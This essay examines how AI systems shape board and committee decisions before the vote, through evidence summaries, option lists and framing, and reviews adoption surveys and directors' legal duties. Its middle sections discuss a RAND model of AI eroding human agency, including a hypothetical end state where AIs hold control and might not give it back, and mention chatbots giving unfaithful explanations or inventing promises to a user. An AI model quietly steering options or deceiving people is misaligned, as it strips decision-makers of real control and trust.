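# How AI Systems Influence Group Decisions Before the Vote: Evidence, Options and Opinion in Boards, Panels and Committees

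## How a group decision is prepared, and where AI enters

Boards of directors, grant panels, court chambers and parliamentary committees all decide as groups. Their members discuss a question and settle it under an agreed rule, usually a majority vote. First, somebody has to gather evidence, draft the options and word the question, and the members read, talk among themselves and form first opinions. This is the pre-decision stage, which includes everything that shapes the group's choice before the formal decision begins. AI systems now do part of the work at this stage, though the members still cast the votes. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that read and write text on request. People use them to search files, summarize reports, propose alternatives and draft agendas.

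People disagree about how using AI to prepare decisions affects a group's control over them. Some think control passes to whoever prepares the decision. Others think the legal duties of directors already deal with the matter, since a director has to read any paper critically, whoever or whatever wrote it. A more hopeful view is that AI can give control back to members who until now relied on a few staff for nearly all their information.

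### From the documents to the vote

Suppose a packaging company has a board of seven, and its chief executive wants to buy a smaller competitor for £80 million. The seller opens a data room, an online archive of about 4,000 contracts, accounts and letters. No director will read them all, so the company's deal team goes through them with outside lawyers and accountants and picks out what seems to matter.

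An AI system can do much of this work. It can sort the whole archive by subject and find every contract that lets a customer cancel if the business changes ownership, a task that junior lawyers do slowly and sometimes badly. But somebody has to tell it what to look for or accept its ranking of what is important. Suppose one customer brings in 30% of the competitor's sales and has this right to cancel. The directors can weigh that clause only if it gets from the data room into their papers. The facts, findings and sources that reach the members are the *evidence set*, which is always smaller than the evidence that exists.

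The deal team then cuts the lawyers' sixty pages to four for the board pack, the papers that directors receive before a meeting. Directors themselves push for shorter papers. In Nasdaq's *Global Governance Pulse* (2026), a survey of 701 people, most of them board members, 39% wanted an executive summary in each section of their papers and 36% wanted the papers to be more concise and dynamic. Summarising is also the job that boards most readily give to AI. According to Fasken, a Canadian law firm that reviewed a later Nasdaq study, the most common uses in board work were drafting executive summaries (67%) and summarising documents or background material (65%). These percentages must refer to people who use AI or are considering it, since only a tenth of that study's respondents said they currently used it in board work.

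The trouble with shortening is much older than AI. In *Organizations* (1958), the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called it *uncertainty absorption*, which happens when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on the conclusions without the evidence. In the packaging case, the lawyers might write that the big customer can cancel, that the seller's managers think it won't, and that nobody has asked the customer. The deal team writes that the customer should stay. The board pack says that the customer base is stable. Nobody has lied, and each step is what a competent person does under a page limit, but the doubt has gone. A director who distrusts the final sentence may have no means of checking it. March and Simon also argued that influence in an organisation depends partly on where uncertainty is absorbed, because everyone further along has to build on the conclusions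 they receive.

An AI system can absorb uncertainty at any of these points, and at a new one, the director's own desk, when it reduces a four-page summary to five bullet points. It could also make the underlying evidence easier to check, if someone sets it up to link each sentence of a summary to the contract clause behind it. A director could then go back to the contract in seconds, which few could do when the information passed through three teams of people.

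The *option set* is the list of alternatives the group is asked to choose among. Here the deal team's paper offers two: buy at £80 million, or decline. It leaves out a minority stake, a long-term supply contract, and an offer that takes effect only if the customer agrees to stay. Management normally drafts the list. Political scientists use the term *agenda control* for power over which alternatives a group votes on and in what order. An AI system can lengthen the list on request, but it can just as easily write a polished case for the two options already there. Some directors already use AI to challenge proposals. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, mentions a director at a company that makes frequent acquisitions who asks an AI system to argue against every deal.

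Even when the facts and options are fixed, someone has to choose how to word them. A paper can accurately describe the purchase as a chance to become second in the market, or as an £80 million bet on a business that gets nearly a third of its sales from one customer. *Framing* is the wording, order and emphasis used to present the same facts or options. It includes details such as whether the acquisition comes first on the agenda or after two hours of routine business. The chief executive's office usually drafts the paper, and the chair and company secretary arrange the agenda. Some boards also use AI at this stage. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026), a survey of board members, reports that 32% of those who answered the question on AI uses named agenda preparation.

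The board pack goes out a week before the meeting. Some directors read all of it, and some paste it into a chatbot and ask for the main risks. Two of them talk on the phone. By the time the chair opens the item, the board has a *group state*, which consists of what the members believe and prefer, what they think the others believe, and who is ready to speak. It is easy to overlook what members think the others believe. If five of the seven directors privately doubt that the customer will stay, but each supposes that the other six are satisfied, nobody may raise the concern. A phone call between two of the doubters could change the group state without altering anyone's opinion of the customer, and so could a chatbot that assures each of them separately that the concern is minor.

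Then they vote. The minutes, which an AI system may also have drafted, record the motion and the count.

### What makes seven directors one agent

Philosophers have asked whether a statement such as "the board approved the purchase" is ever more than shorthand for what the board's members did. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that it can be, and a lot of later work builds on theirs. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports List's definition of an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states encoding how it would like things to be, and the capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both. The definition doesn't require a brain, so a firm or a court can satisfy it if its members have organised it suitably.

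Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes five elements of suitable organisation. First, the group must be able to pursue its purposes across varied circumstances. He contrasts a company with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. The strangers act together, but there is no fact about what they would do as a group in a different emergency because, unlike a board, they have no procedure for working it out. Second, the members must go along with the procedure intentionally, though not necessarily gladly or even voluntarily. Third, they must authorise a voice to speak for the group, so that what it declares becomes the group's view. Fourth, unless they adopt one person's voice, they must construct a common one. Fifth, a group with such a voice can commit itself, as the packaging company does when it signs the purchase contract.

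The fourth element is harder than it sounds, because majority voting alone can leave a group with contradictory positions. Suppose the purchase makes sense only if the big customer will stay and the price is fair in that case. The directors divide as follows.

| | Customer will stay | Price is fair if it does | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors 1 and 2 | yes | no | no |
| Directors 3, 4 and 5 | yes | yes | yes |
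| Directors 6 and 7 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–2 | yes, 5–2 | no, 4–3 |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board as a whole accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, and says a similar problem is liable to arise under almost any procedure that fixes the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue alone. His simplest remedy is a straw vote. The members vote on each issue in turn, check each result against the earlier ones, and if the results conflict, identify the votes responsible and decide which to give up. The vote count doesn't determine that choice. They might decide that the customer will leave after all, that the price is too high, or that they should buy. The group therefore has to form a judgment of its own, which takes more than adding up its members' views.

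The outcome here depends on how the decision is prepared. If the directors vote only on the question "Do you approve the purchase?", they reject it by four to three, and the clash never comes to light. If they are asked to endorse the two premises, and the purchase is treated as the consequence, the same seven people with the same opinions approve it. An AI system could be quite useful at the checking step, which is a matter of logic. But the group constructs its voice by deciding which judgment to give up. When a drafter, human or machine, settles that in the wording of the resolution, the directors take over a voice that somebody else has made. Pettit's text does not discuss board papers or AI, but this seems a natural extension of his argument.

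A board does not stop being an agent because AI wrote its papers. The five conditions do not require members to be well informed. They may understand the organisation "well or badly", in Pettit's phrase, and still count as acquiescing in it. A board that has never heard of the cancellation clause still has goals, a procedure, a recognised voice and the power to sign contracts, so it is an agent, though a badly informed one. However, it is less able to form reliable representations, which Pettit also requires, at least in normal conditions. One test is to ask how the board would have voted had the customer been about to leave. If the pack would still have described the customer base as stable, the board's decision did not respond to the fact that mattered most.

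Collective agency here means a group's capacity to form judgments and aims through its own procedures and to act on them. On this account, a board can have more or less of it. Gehring and Marx (2023), in *Group Actors*, also treat collective agency as a matter of degree, and measure it by a group's autonomy and the resources it controls.

Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. Gehring and Marx point out that much of political science treats a committee as an arena in which individuals pursue their own ends, and the committee's "action" as shorthand for what those individuals do. Fourie recounts a philosophical objection from Manuel Velasquez, who held that actions always originate in the members and that a group has intentions only in an "as if" sense. Someone who agrees with Velasquez can still worry about the packaging board, because each of its seven members votes on evidence that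 other people or systems selected, and each can be misled by it. But they cannot also object that a procedure which used to belong to the group now expresses somebody else's judgment.

### How much of this already happens

Nobody knows precisely how widely boards use AI. Published estimates range from about a tenth of boards to a large majority of directors, largely because surveys differed in who answered and what counted as use.

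The low figures come from Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, whose governance division sells tools to boards. *AI in the Boardroom* (Morrison, 2026) describes a study that Nasdaq released in May 2026 with the Society for Corporate Governance, an American association of governance professionals, drawing on a roundtable and a benchmarking survey. Fasken reports on a Nasdaq study from the same month, presumably this one, in which 10% of respondents were using AI in connection with board work, 46% were exploring, testing or planning it, and 40% had no plans to use it. Fasken also cites 8% whose board uses an approved tool. That number matches Nasdaq's *Pulse* survey from November and December 2025, so the 10% and the 8% probably come from different groups of people, and the difference between them is not a reliable measure of unapproved use. The 8% is also only about 56 respondents, and the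 *Pulse* figures on what boards do with their approved tools (71% summarise information, 57% prepare minutes) are based only on their answers.

The study's estimate for private use is much higher. "By some accounts", roughly two-thirds of board members use AI in their role as directors, though Fasken's summary gives no source for this figure. The Diligent Institute, the research arm of the board-software company Diligent, similarly reports that 66% of boards use AI in the boardroom. Only 3% in the same research had fully integrated AI into risk oversight and strategic decisions, so most of the 66% must use it in more limited ways.

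Surveys of directors tend to find that many use AI. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) reports that 69% of directors used AI to support board work in 2025. In the Norwegian survey about 73% used AI at least experimentally, though only a fifth did so often. Lang and colleagues caution that this result is best read as an upper bound, because only 777 of an estimated 70,000 people reached by the invitations gave usable answers, and those interested in AI were more likely to reply. Among users who described their uses, some 40% had AI pre-read or summarise board materials, about 20% used it for risk assessment and 19% for scenario planning. Of those who named a type of tool, 82% used public services such as ChatGPT. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a similar pattern in an American survey, where roughly 30% of directors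 had used generative AI to summarise board books or meeting materials and 45% had used it to prepare for discussions or compare their company with others.

Asking a company whether its directors use AI won't settle the question, because the company often doesn't know. In the survey behind *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), most respondents were unsure whether their directors used AI tools at all. In *ASIC v Bekier* (March 2026), the Federal Court of Australia thought it naive to deny that many directors use AI informally to prepare for meetings, but that is a judge's impression rather than a measurement.

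Vendors produced or helped produce nearly all these figures. Diligent, OnBoard and Board Intelligence sell software to boards, and so does Orgbrain, which carried out the Norwegian survey with researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics. A high figure for private use of consumer chatbots gives these companies a good argument for buying an approved product. But Nasdaq also has products to sell and reports the lowest numbers, so commercial interest can hardly explain the whole spread. The safest reading is that formal adoption was low in late 2025 and early 2026 and that informal use was considerably higher, though nobody has measured the difference well.

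Board Intelligence (2026) surveyed more than 400 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs at companies with over £50 million in turnover, and found that 84% of boards were debating which decisions should be human-led and which AI-led. Birchall reports a narrower measure from a survey by the same firm, in which 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing the question. Both figures concern final decisions, and a board could reserve all of those for humans while still leaving the preparation to AI.

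Lloyds Banking Group is an example of formal adoption. In April 2026 it became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London Stock Exchange, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Board Intelligence built the agent, which has access to confidential papers, according to Quinn in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*. Directors and executives use it to analyse material before high-level meetings, plan agendas and look for bias in their own reasoning. ScotlandIS's *Lloyds Banking Group becomes first FTSE 100 firm to bring AI into* adds that the agent's training covers mergers and acquisitions, which would include a decision like the packaging board's. Much of the public detail comes from a single report in *The Times*, and the bank's own description is more modest. Its corporate governance director told Retail Banker International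 that Lloyds was "trialling" AI tools to prepare better for discussions. Nothing published so far shows whether the agent has changed a decision.

A few organisations have gone further and given an AI system a role in board meetings. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* reports that International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi has a non-voting observer called Aiden Insight, and that the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales has a virtual adviser called Alice Ing. In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI system called SKAI to its board with voting rights. Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive says SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

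SKAI has understandably attracted attention, but it is the easier case in one respect because it has only one vote. The other directors can see how it voted and argue with it or outvote it, and a regulator can object to its presence. On the packaging board, the purchase failed by four votes to three, and directors 6 and 7 voted against it because they doubted that the customer would stay. If a chatbot's summary of the pack had left out the cancellation clause and both had stopped doubting as a result, the purchase would have passed by five votes to two, and the minutes would have listed only the seven human directors.

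## The view that control passes to whoever prepares the choice

People who think that control passes to whoever prepares a decision regard cases like the packaging board's missing clause as normal. In their view, a vote settles only what is still open after someone has chosen the evidence, the options and the wording, so a group can vote on every decision while someone else makes most of the choice.

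### Keeping matters off the table

The argument is much older than AI. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied who held power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at whose side won public disputes over matters such as redevelopment and schools. Different people won on different matters, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. A year later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in "Two Faces of Power" that this method covered only half of the subject. Powerful people can also prevent an argument from taking place, by supporting customs and procedures that confine debate to matters harmless to them. Bachrach and Baratz later called this nondecision-making. Stone (2006), in *Peter Bachrach and Morton S. Baratz. 1962. “Two Faces of Power”*, describes their position as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist. They didn't defend the sociologists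 who had found a ruling elite by asking who was reputed to be powerful, nor did they accept Dahl's reassuring picture.

In one of their examples, a professor who resents a long-standing policy resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing. He may fear that his colleagues will think him disloyal, expect nobody to agree with him, or believe that the procedure would block his proposal anyway. Someone who studied only the votes would conclude that the faculty was content with the policy. The group state keeps the professor silent, in particular what he supposes the others believe. Nobody has stopped him from speaking, and his opinion of the policy has not changed.

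From the start, the difficulty with this idea has been observing a matter that never came up, since silence can also mean that people are satisfied. Bachrach and Baratz were still defending their position thirteen years later in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), a reply to the political scientist Geoffrey Debnam. The difficulty is smaller for a board than for a city, because a board's preparation leaves files. An investigator can compare the data room with the board pack and find that the cancellation clause was left out of the pack, but an option that nobody wrote down is harder to find.

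Jordan-Zachery writes in the encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* that people can also break the silence by widening participation in the decision, which requires participants who know more. On a board, such a participant might be a director with her own contacts among the competitor's customers.

### Counting coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to find a way to measure the problem that Bachrach and Baratz described in words. Both work at RAND, an American research organisation, Moon as a mathematician and Boudreaux as a policy researcher. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a choice.

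Their model is built on the *decisive coalition*, a set of members who, if they agree, settle the group's choice whatever the rest want. On a board of seven under majority rule, any four or more directors form one. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive, so the minimal coalitions on this board are the groups of exactly four. There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 840 ways to pick four directors in order, and each group of four appears in 24 of them, so the board has 840 ÷ 24 = 35 minimal decisive coalitions.

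Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. On the packaging board, the distribution is even because every director belongs to 20 of the 35 minimal coalitions. The minimal size is four, and every member of every coalition is human. Measuring these each year would show whether they were changing and whether the change was speeding up.

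They also identify three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. *Human disenfranchisement* means fewer humans hold decision-making roles. If the packaging company abolished two seats and handed their work to software, three of the remaining five directors would make a majority, and only 10 minimal coalitions would remain. *AI enfranchisement* means AI systems gain decision-making power, as SKAI did at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. *AI agenda control* means AI systems shape which alternatives reach the humans who decide. The table applies all three to the packaging board. Its numbers follow from majority rule and are not RAND's.

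| Board | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven human directors | 35 | 4 | 35 |
| Five human directors, two seats abolished | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Five human directors, two AI members | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| Seven human directors, AI drafts the options | 35 | 4 | 35 |

The fall from 35 to 5 exaggerates what the two AI members could do. Humans still hold five of the seven votes, and any four of them who agree will win. Of the other 30 coalitions, 20 consist of one AI system and three humans, and 10 of both systems and two humans. The AI members can't pass a motion without human votes until they hold four seats. The composition metric measures how often humans can decide without any help from AI, not how often an AI system gets its way. Even a single AI seat would reduce the all-human coalitions from 35 to 15.

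The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In a finite group, every decisive coalition contains a minimal one, so if there is only one minimal coalition, every decisive coalition contains it. Each of its members can therefore block any proposal, and together they can pass one without anyone else's support. People outside the coalition have no influence on the outcome.

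On its own, however, that description also fits a jury that must be unanimous. A jury of twelve has exactly one minimal decisive coalition, all twelve jurors, and few people would call that a loss of human agency. Whether the terminal state is frightening depends on who is in the coalition, which the composition metric shows. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux specifies that the AIs are in control in the hypothetical end state.

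He gives three reasons why such a state could be irreversible: the AIs would have to agree to give power back, humans might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing systems embedded in so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. These reasons apply more to a civilisation than to a company. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary from a Christian advocacy group, describes the RAND study as being about humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. The packaging board could cancel its software contract next month without needing the AI's agreement. But if the company dismissed its deal team and relied on AI for five years, it might have nobody left who could work through a data room, and would then depend on the system much as Boudreaux describes.

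### When the AI only drafts the menu

The last row of the table matters most here, and it is identical to the first. An AI system that drafts the list of options takes no seat and removes nobody from one, so none of the three metrics changes for the board's vote. The distribution is the same, the minimal size is still four, and all 35 coalitions still consist only of humans.

This is a problem for the model, because its makers consider agenda control a real danger. Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three mechanisms and "practically invisible". He says the options that the AI excludes "are just not there anymore", so the humans wouldn't know about them. Yet RAND's summary of the model doesn't explain how the metrics would count a choice that never reached a vote. It recommends that researchers design benchmarks for AI's influence on which alternatives reach human decision-makers.

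A modeller could fill the gap by asking, for each option that exists, including those left out of the board paper, which coalitions can bring it about. Suppose five of the seven directors would prefer an offer that takes effect only if the big customer agrees to stay, but the AI system has listed only buying at £80 million and declining. If the board may vote only on listed options, no group of directors can get the conditional offer. The smallest coalitions that can are the 35 made up of the AI system and any four directors. On this wider count, the AI system belongs to every minimal coalition for that option, even though it has no seat or vote.

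Suppose that any director may propose an amendment, as directors on most boards can in practice. Four directors who want the conditional offer can then propose and pass it, and the count returns to 35 all-human coalitions. So whether the board has formally lost control depends less on the AI system than on the board's rules of procedure. Someone who holds the view can answer that a right to amend is little use if nobody thinks of the better option. That answer is persuasive only for some options. An experienced director will probably think of a conditional offer unprompted, but she won't think of taking over a supply contract that lies unread among 4,000 documents.

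An agenda-setter can leave things out, and can sometimes also decide which option wins by choosing the order of the votes. The coalition count for a simple majority doesn't measure either power.

Boudreaux also suggests some practical warning signs: how often humans override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the system handles one task or many. The override rate has the same weakness as the coalition count, because a board could reject half of the recommendations it receives and still choose every time from a list that somebody else had cut down. The range of tasks is more useful here, because it would show when the company secretary went from asking the system to summarise the options to asking it to propose them.

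### Options that are already on someone else's terms

RAND's account of agenda control is about missing alternatives, but Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, gives a reason to doubt that a longer list would solve the problem. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for confronting a big decision as one's own. Such decisions transform the person who makes them, can't easily be undone, and leave behind a life not lived. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with converting, in which something overrides the person's agency, and with drifting, in which someone enters a new life through inertia or small steps. Ji argues that AI systems can keep the outward signs of opting while people in fact convert or drift. This "illusion of opting" can arise even when people have plenty of options.

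It can do so because authority, as Ji describes it, works by forming the option space. Before anyone compares alternatives, someone has turned need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability so that a system can handle them. A grant panel that receives forty proposals ranked by predicted citations has plenty to choose from, but somebody has already decided what counts as merit. If the packaging board asked an AI system for more options, it might receive nine ways to structure the purchase, each scored by its effect on third-year earnings. That criterion favours buying, and a long-term supply contract would score badly, because profits from the competitor count only if the company owns it.

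Drift is at least as easy to imagine on a board. The directors approve exploratory talks about an acquisition in March, exclusive negotiations in April and £600,000 of professional fees in May. By June, rejecting the acquisition means writing off the fees and disappointing everyone who worked on it, though none of the three earlier papers included the question of whether to buy. If one AI system drafts all four papers, each can follow smoothly from the one before.

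Ji's argument is conceptual, and its opening examples concern individuals. In one, a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry believed a chatbot that promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and he prepared for a meeting that the chatbot had invented. Ji means the argument to cover groups and mentions systems that guide an organisation towards a strategy, but gives no case of this happening to a committee. The idea is also hard to apply, because a board's minutes would look nearly the same whether it chose a purchase or drifted into it. One would have to ask the directors whether they had understood the criterion and could have changed it, and their answers would not be easy to score.

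Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, make the bolder claim that AI has given power a fourth face. The first three are Dahl's public decisions, Bachrach and Baratz's agendas, and what the political theorist Steven Lukes considered the deepest form of power, shaping what people want so that they never think of objecting. The fourth, *pre-emptive power*, works by anticipating what is likely to happen and shaping the outcome in advance. Tumin and Edelmann argue that by the time traders, doctors or regulators take a visible decision, AI systems have already filtered out or weighted many of the possible futures.

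Their definitions limit how far this view applies to boards. They separate anticipatory influence, which shapes the information and options that others see, from pre-emptive power, which also requires that a system can act on its forecasts. When forecasts "merely decorate a report", they write, their power is limited. By that test, an AI-written summary in a board pack has only anticipatory influence. A system would gain pre-emptive power if the company connected its forecasts to the agenda, for example by setting its risk system to bring a customer to the board's attention only when the predicted chance of losing that customer passed 40%. A customer who stayed at 35% would then never come up, and no person would have decided on any particular occasion to leave them out.

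That arrangement is worrying, but it looks a lot like the second face of power, with a number in place of the official who screens the agenda. Somebody picked the 40%, as Tumin and Edelmann partly acknowledge when they write that such systems always reflect earlier choices about design and control. Their main additions to Bachrach and Baratz are the speed of the filtering and the fact that it runs continuously after the initial choice.

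Another argument against delegation doesn't depend on how well the AI does the work. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, hold that agenda-setting, the formation of a common will and the final choice are core democratic functions, and that people can't outsource them without undermining what makes them worthwhile. A parliamentary committee that let a system choose its inquiries would lose something even if the system chose very well, because citizens elect representatives partly so that people answerable to them decide what deserves attention. The argument is weaker for the packaging company, whose shareholders mostly want the board to buy good businesses and avoid bad ones, and might happily accept an AI system's shortlist if it led to better acquisitions.

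### What a human staff could not already do

Management, clerks and advisers have always drafted the options, and Boudreaux's description of the excluded option that nobody knows about would apply equally well to a chief executive's office in 1962. In the table, a board scores 35 out of 35 whether its papers come from a scheming chief of staff or an AI. The wider count adds the drafter to every coalition, so all the coalitions are entirely human if the chief of staff drafts the papers, and none are if an AI does. That distinction makes sense if the worry is whether humanity keeps control of its institutions. It is much less useful to seven directors who want to know whether they themselves are in control, because they lose as much control to a human drafter as to an AI.

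If AI makes things worse for the directors, then, it must differ in some way from a human staff. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues claim that AI can intensify existing inequalities of power by changing the economics of participation, attention and oversight. They don't claim that it creates those inequalities from scratch.

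Scale is the difference they argue for most fully. A single AI-written comment to a public agency does no harm, but a million polished, legitimate ones can be more than the agency can read. They add that even when every comment comes from a real person, officials can no longer treat a well-argued letter as a sign that its author cares a great deal. This is a serious problem for a parliamentary committee that invites public evidence, but it matters little to the packaging board, which receives one pack a month whoever writes it. Tumin and Edelmann also rely on speed and scale, but they assert the effect on power more than they demonstrate it, and most of their examples are settings like trading and triage, where thousands of decisions are made.

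When many boards rely on the same AI system to prepare their choices, they can all miss the same option. Suppose fifty boards are considering similar purchases, each with its own human drafter who has a one-in-five chance of leaving out the option of a supply contract. About ten boards will miss it. If all fifty instead rely on one AI system with the same chance of leaving it out, the expected number is still ten, but either all fifty boards miss it or none does. No single board could notice the change, because its own risk is still one in five, but a regulator or an investor with shares in all fifty companies would have good reason to care.

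Something similar can happen inside a single boardroom. If seven directors each read the pack themselves, there are seven chances for someone to notice that nothing supports its claim of a "stable" customer base. If most of them paste the pack into the same chatbot that helped to draft it, those chances are no longer independent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how reliance on similarly tuned models narrows the range of ideas that people express. They are writing about public debate, so applying this to boards is an inference. The Norwegian directors' reliance on public chatbots makes the inference somewhat plausible, though the survey doesn't show how many of them sat on the same board or used the same model.

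The opacity of AI systems is more often assumed than shown. A director can ask the deal team why the paper doesn't include the option of a minority stake, and watch their faces as they answer. She can ask an AI system too, but its explanation may not match the process that produced the list of options. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues include such unfaithful reasoning among the limitations that make institutions less transparent. But a company can keep the system's instructions and drafts, and it can rerun the request with one document removed, which it can't do with a person. People also misremember their reasons and sometimes lie about them. Whether the AI is more opaque than a person depends largely on what records the company has kept.

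Tumin and Edelmann ask who framed the objectives, chose the data and set the thresholds, and who answers for it when things go wrong. These are the right questions, but concluding that nobody is accountable requires assuming that the answer is nobody. In the packaging company, an executive still signs the paper, and the directors can dismiss him. It is more realistic to assume that nobody is accountable where part of the influence comes from the AI developer, which chose the model's defaults and has never heard of the company. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue similarly that when a state buys a frontier model, some authority over values passes from elected officials to the developer that built its own rules into the model.

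The developer's case also shows that the board can lose control without anyone else gaining it, although "control passes to whoever prepares the choice" implies that the two happen together. If a system leaves out the supply contract because such contracts rarely appear in the papers it was trained on, the board chooses from a poorer list, but nobody wanted that result or benefits from it. Bachrach and Baratz wrote about people who keep a matter off the table because it threatens them. Habitually leaving out an option does similar damage to the decision even when it serves nobody's interest, but it may be easier to correct because nobody will defend it.

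When someone does gain, it is likely to be the person who instructs the system. Lazar and Cuéllar warn that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton", bypassing the human checks around them. The same could happen on a smaller scale in a company. A chief executive who wanted the purchase used to need a dozen lawyers, accountants and analysts to prepare the paper, and any one of them might have insisted on keeping the cancellation clause in it or mentioned the clause to a director. With an AI system, he could prepare the same paper with two people, and the system would not raise the clause privately with a director. It might still flag the clause to him, perhaps more reliably than a tired junior lawyer would, but he would be the one who decided whether the warning went into the pack.

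## The view that existing duties already cover AI-prepared papers

People who think existing duties are sufficient point out that the packaging company's chief executive could leave a warning out of the board pack before he had an AI system, and that company law already makes him answer for it. They regard an AI-drafted brief as staff work, which someone at the company requests and someone signs. They think directors should read it as sceptically as a paper from the finance department. If the purchase goes wrong because of a bad summary, they consider blaming the software no better an excuse than blaming the deal team.

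Rules that don't mention a technology also don't go out of date when it changes. In December 2025, Australia's government announced that it would rely on existing, "largely technology-neutral" laws to govern AI in general. In *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture he gave as Chief Justice of New South Wales, Bell (2026) examines what those laws mean for directors.

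### What a director owes, and when she may rely on others

Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act sets the *duty of care*, which requires a director to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use as a director of a company in the same circumstances. No director can check everything, so she may generally rely on what management tells her without verifying it, unless she knows facts that make this unreasonable, or would know them if she took ordinary care. She must enquire once something would make a prudent director suspicious.

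If someone challenges her reliance in court, section 189 requires the court to presume that it was reasonable, unless the challenger proves otherwise, when she meets three conditions. First, the information must come from a suitable source, such as an employee whom she believes on reasonable grounds to be reliable and competent, a professional adviser acting within their expertise, or another director, officer or board committee acting within their authority. Second, she must rely on it in good faith. Third, she must assess it independently in light of what she knows about the company.

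Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a similar rule in section 141(e) of its corporation law. It protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and committees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. It doesn't separately require an independent assessment, but Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that directors can't rely on such material blindly. Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. The court found them grossly negligent and denied them section 141(e)'s protection.

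Boards remain responsible for supervising the work they delegate. Australian directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or any other person. Each director remains responsible for what the delegate does unless she had reasonable grounds to believe, after making proper inquiry if the circumstances called for it, that the delegate was reliable and competent and would act within the duties that bind directors. Directors must also examine some matters themselves. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Staff had prepared the accounts and auditors had reviewed them, but the Federal Court held the directors liable because they knew or should have known about the debts and could have spotted the mistake by reading carefully.

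These duties are the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the paper. If an AI system writes that the competitor's customer base is "stable", the executive who signs the paper is still an employee whose competence the directors must judge, and they must still assess the claim themselves. Australia's business judgment rule protects directors who make an honest decision on an informed basis and rationally believe that it serves the company. Bell considers it "extremely doubtful" that the rule would protect a director who simply adopted a bot's recommendation, because her belief must rest on her own reasoning.

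The same duty could count against a director who refuses to use AI. Bell discusses academics who argue that being properly informed may come to include consulting AI tools, particularly for decisions that involve a lot of data. He thinks requiring boards to search everything available online may be too prescriptive, and that they should ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide. For the packaging board, that might well include asking whether anyone has searched all 4,000 documents in the data room.

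### What reached the board of Star

The most detailed recent test of these duties did not involve AI. ASIC, Australia's companies regulator, sued eleven former directors and executives of the Star Entertainment Group, a casino company, over their handling of money-laundering risks. Two executives settled before the trial. The Federal Court decided the claims against the other nine in *ASIC v Bekier* [2026] FCA 196. They were the chief executive, Matthias Bekier; the company secretary and chief lawyer, Paula Martin; and seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not help run the business day to day.

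Star did a lot of business with junkets, firms that bring high-spending gamblers to casinos. The largest was Suncity, which had its own gaming room at Star, Salon 95. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) puts Star's turnover from Suncity at about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year and A$5.9 billion in 2019.

In May 2018, the accounting firm KPMG gave Star two reports on its defences against money laundering. Lawyers Weekly's *The case against Star's chief legal officer* reports that KPMG found, among other things, that junkets were generally "higher risk" but Star had no formal risk assessments for them. Star had apparently done only limited checks on the people who ran the junkets. For the gamblers, it had searched a single database and had no information on where their money came from.

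The non-executive directors received only a summary, which according to JD Supra's *The Star Decision* did not go into these deficiencies. It said there were "management agreed actions" for each of KPMG's recommendations. This was uncertainty absorption done entirely by people. KPMG found that Star knew little about where its customers' money came from, and that finding reached the board as a list of tasks that management was handling.

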